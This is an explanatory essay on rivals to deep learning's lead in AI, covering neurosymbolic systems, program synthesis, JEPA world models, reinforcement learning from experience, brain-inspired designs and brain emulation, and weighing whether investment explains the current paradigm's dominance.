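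The practice languages had contained only rules that produce two to eight circles. The network could learn a word that means "repeat three times" but not one that means "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without any rules that produce four circles. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although they had practiced on rules that produce fewer or more than four circles. Lake and Baroni had warned that their method would not carry over to kinds of task outside the practice range.

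People might also fail some of the new instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, but tested nobody. They also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why no mind understands only one of two such sentences, and that behaving correctly doesn't provide one. This is a fair point about the science of the mind, but a machine needs only the right behaviour to do a person's work.

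These networks are also tiny. GPT-4, which is vastly larger but received no special practice, scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. Newer evidence about large models comes from the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require a solver to combine several rules it has just worked out. The best models now score above 95% on them.

Reviews from 2025, which predate those scores, disagree about how much of the problem remains. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds that the gap with people remains but is "smaller than ever before", and adds that people themselves often use shortcuts instead of strict rules. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained across many tasks handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.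 Like people, it learned better when similar examples were grouped together.

So far, the most effective way to make neural networks generalize systematically has been to train the same kind of network differently. But the networks improve only at what they practise in training, and critics can reasonably object that a person who can repeat something eight times needs no practice to do it nine times.

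### Networks with symbols added

The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a related objection since the 1990s. Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, such as 0010 (two) and 0110 (six), so the last digit is always 0. A person sees at once that the rule is "copy the input", but the network, shown 0111 (seven), will usually answer 0110. The slope for each weight is proportional to its input, and the input for the last digit was always zero, so gradient descent never adjusted the weights attached to it.

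A symbolic program doesn't have this problem, because its rule is written for a variable x that can stand for anything. Marcus therefore wants hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, in which networks handle perception and intuition while symbols handle exact rules. A transformer would avoid this particular failure, since it uses the same weights at every position and can copy the last digit the same way it copies the others. But the failure to repeat something nine times is similar.

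AlphaGeometry, a hybrid of a symbolic engine and a language model that Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google published in 2024, shows how much each part can contribute. The engine uses fixed rules to derive everything it can from a geometry problem. If it doesn't find a proof, the language model suggests something to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again. To prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, for example, the model might suggest marking the midpoint of the base, because a line from there to the opposite corner splits the figure into two identical triangles. The test consisted of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

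| System | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Best earlier symbolic program | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with hand-written rules for what to add | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

Other researchers soon raised the purely symbolic score to 21 by combining older methods, so the symbolic approach was more capable than the first results suggested. But the hybrids did not keep their advantage for long. Google DeepMind needed both AlphaGeometry's successor and a system that wrote Lean proofs to reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad. A year later, its Gemini model and a model from OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, with no symbolic engine.

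Marcus can point out that leading models now routinely write and run code. This makes most commercial systems hybrids in a loose sense and supports his view that exact tools help. It is much weaker evidence for a rival to deep learning, because the network determines what code to write and how to use the result.

### Searching for programs

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, wants to add a different kind of learning to deep learning. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he distinguishes judging by similarity, as in recognising a beetle, from finding exactly the same structure in two things, as when a programmer notices that two functions do the same job. He thinks deep learning is very good at the first and almost incapable of the second. A network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained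 for lists of ten, while a few lines of Python can sort lists of any length.

Program synthesis looks for those few lines automatically. The computer assembles candidate programs from building blocks until one reproduces all the examples, and two or three examples may be enough. The main obstacle is the number of candidates. With 50 building blocks, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, programs of ten steps, and checking a million of them a second would take about 3,100 years. If a neural network narrowed each step to the three most promising blocks, only 59,049 programs would remain. But even if the right block were among those three 95% of the time at each step, the search would find the program in only about 60% of cases.

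Chollet therefore describes deep learning as half of the solution: "Program synthesis isn't its replacement; it is its complement." In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine the two.

Chollet's strongest evidence came from before reasoning models. He estimates that developers scaled up base models about 50,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, while their score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to about 10%. Scores jumped when systems began to search or learn during the test. Chollet counts a long chain of reasoning as a form of search through possible programs, so he can claim reasoning models as a partial confirmation of his view, though they are also language models trained by gradient descent. His textbook's claim that language models cannot combine the functions they have learned now looks too strong, since coding models do this routinely, and some of the best systems for ARC search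 by having a language model write programs and then testing them.

### Predicting a summary of what comes next

Yann LeCun wants world models to replace language models at the centre of AI. World models are networks that predict what will happen, including the results of their own actions. LeCun objects to predicting every pixel and instead proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

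Suppose each frame of a video consists of two numbers, the position of a rolling ball and the angle of a leaf that flutters at random between 0 and 10. A network can learn to predict the ball. If every leaf angle is equally likely, the guess that minimizes the average squared error is 5, which still leaves an error of about 8.3 however long the network trains. In a JEPA, one network, the encoder, turns each frame into a short summary, and another predicts the summary of the next frame. The summary can leave out the leaf, so the prediction error can fall to zero.

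If the encoder summarises every frame as 0, the prediction is always perfect but the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One common remedy is to produce the target summaries with a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly and that gradient descent does not adjust directly.

The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, roughly 1% of the estimated length of the largest public collection. The robot receives a picture of the goal. The model predicts a summary of the result of each of many possible movements and chooses the movement whose summary is closest to the summary of that picture. Meta reported success rates of 65–80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in laboratories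 that had supplied no training data.

That is an impressive use of little robot data, though people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. The skill is also narrow, and does not yet come close to the range of a language model, which can translate, program and prove theorems.

LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, he and his co-authors argue that the errors of models that write one token at a time "diverge exponentially with prediction length". Such compounding makes long tasks hard, but the argument assumes that a model cannot notice and correct a mistake. Reasoning models often do, and METR's researchers attribute part of the growth in time horizons to models recovering from mistakes.

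### Learning from experience instead of from people

Richard Sutton, whose observation about general methods and compute supports DeepMind's first claim, is also a critic of language models. He helped found reinforcement learning and thinks a machine should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, made this case in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect useful human data to run out, and propose agents that act in the world for months or years and learn from measurable results, such as a user's sleep or exam marks.

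The best demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, which learned Go without any human games. Suppose its network gives three possible moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A search explores 800 continuations, 200 of them from the first move, 560 from the second and 40 from the third. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's proportions of 25%, 70% and 5%, and also teaches it to predict who eventually won. The improved network makes the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

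Go suits this method because a computer can simulate it perfectly and quickly. If each of those games had been a one-day laboratory experiment, a single robot would have needed about 13,400 years to run them all. Better algorithms reduce the number of attempts needed. In 2021 a descendant of this program, EfficientZero, learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each, and its median score was slightly higher than the human testers'. Atari games also have an automatic score, which most work lacks.

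Sutton has said that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", because squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Rothschild (2026) replies in *The New Associationism* that deep learning's successes, including superhuman game play, come from turning very different problems into supervised learning, in which a system corrects its output against a target. AlphaGo Zero fits this description because its search produces the targets. On this account, learning from experience and learning from text use the same mechanism, but differ in how much work it takes to produce the correction.

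Sutton also criticises deep learning itself. In 2024 he, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth because the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. The researchers fixed this by repeatedly resetting a few of the least useful units to random weights while gradient descent trained the rest, so their method is still a form of deep learning.

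Silver has left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in 2026. Language-model developers have already adopted part of his approach by using reinforcement learning on tasks that computers can score. He and Sutton want systems to keep learning after release, using rewards that come from the world.

### Copying the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who wrote the essay *Foom & Doom 2*, expects AGI to come from the brain's learning algorithm. He thinks that most of the human brain, including the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life, while a smaller, older part supplies innate drives such as hunger and curiosity. The learning part builds a model of the world and makes plans, and the older part determines which results feel good. An AI system with the same division would learn continually from modest amounts of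 data.

Byrnes says nobody has invented the algorithm, so his approach has no test score. Existing brain-inspired designs provide little evidence for it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights and combines a slow and a fast network, modeled on the different speeds at which brain regions work. In 2025 ARC Prize confirmed that it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which was very high for a model that small. But when the foundation replaced the two-speed design with a transformer of similar size, the score hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly.

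Brain emulation would copy a particular brain by scanning its wiring and simulating every neuron, so researchers would not have to understand how the brain produces thought. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly from a map of about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions.

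The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many as the fly's. Another obstacle is that a wiring map does not show how connections change with experience, and the fly simulation did not learn. An accurate emulation of a human brain would necessarily match human abilities, which no other approach guarantees, but emulation is also the approach furthest from achieving that match.

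### Which definition each rival breaks

The table sorts these approaches by which definitions of the current paradigm they would fit: a narrow one (language models), a middle one (deep learning) and DeepMind's broad one (learning and search, scaled up with compute and data).

| Approach | Notable result | Language models | Deep learning | Learning and search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | No | No | Search only |
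| Networks plus symbols (Marcus) | AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Guided program search (Chollet) | An open model that checks its own programs scored 56.67% on ARC-AGI-2 | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Predicting summaries (LeCun) | V-JEPA 2 placed 65–80% of unfamiliar objects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from experience (Sutton, Silver) | AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo 100–0 | No | Yes | Yes |
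| Brain-like learning (Byrnes) | None | No | Depends on the algorithm | Yes |
| Brain emulation | A simulated fly brain predicted feeding circuits | No | No | No |

LeCun and Silver reject only the narrow definition. If their companies succeed, language models will lose their lead, but deep learning will remain the leading approach. Sutton wants to change how networks learn, but his published fixes still use gradient descent. Marcus and Chollet think deep learning is insufficient on its own, but both want to keep it as a component. Whether their position counts against deep learning's lead therefore depends on how much of a hybrid system's success one credits to the neural network, and coding agents have made that harder to settle.

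DeepMind's sixth claim is easiest to defend under the broad definition, which also gives it the least content. The only clear competitors are then hand-written rules and brain emulation, and neither is close. The claim is less secure under the narrow definition, because methods other than language models already lead at Go and may come to lead in robotics. The claim holds so far for deep learning, because the rivals with good results all contain neural networks, and those without them have either fallen behind or produced nothing that researchers can compare.

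### Does the lead reflect the money?

Some critics think this comparison is unfair. LeCun and his co-authors complain that the dominance of GPT-style designs slows progress, and The Decoder quotes them as saying that "homogeneity kills research". Chollet said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success drew attention away from other ideas and led companies to stop publishing their best research.

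Many researchers preferred other techniques to neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s, which shows that a field can neglect a good method for a long time. But the history of neural networks also suggests that it does not take much money to show that a good method works. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 trained for less than a week on two graphics cards. In 2017 the first transformer set a record in English-to-French translation after training for three and a half days on eight chips.

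Defenders of the current paradigm reply that the laboratories would adopt any rival that worked, because a firm that could match a competitor's model at a tenth of the cost would have a strong reason to switch. Laboratories have adopted each other's methods before. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which came from Google, and the industry took up reasoning training within months of o1. Companies also fund some of the alternatives themselves, as Meta did with JEPA and Google with AlphaGeometry.

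The reply works best for methods that show an advantage in a small test and run on existing chips. It is weaker for methods that outperform others only at large scale, as transformers did in image recognition, because somebody would have to pay for a large training run before seeing any benefit. It hardly applies to brain emulation, which needs decades of microscopy before it could compete with a chatbot.

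Contests that give every entrant the same resources are a fairer test. In the first public ARC contest, in 2020, a hand-written program search won with about 20%, while deep learning entries scored almost nothing. Critics of deep learning had chosen the task, and anyone could have built on the winning symbolic method, but by 2024 a neural network that trained itself on each puzzle had taken first place. BabyLM, which limits every entrant to the same small amount of text, has had only neural winners, though it attracts people who already work on language models.

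These contests reduce the advantage of money without removing it. The ARC entrants could start from open models that large companies had spent heavily to pretrain, but a program search had no pretrained model to build on. So investment probably explains part of deep learning's lead, but it is unlikely to explain the whole reversal on ARC, where the networks also had to adapt to puzzles that were not in their training data.

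The new companies will make the complaint easier to test. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised about $1 billion. By comparison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost at least $100 million to train. If either company overtakes language models at a broad range of tasks, the critics will have been right that the industry neglected a better idea. But both companies plan to train neural networks, and no method that works without them seems to have received comparable funding.
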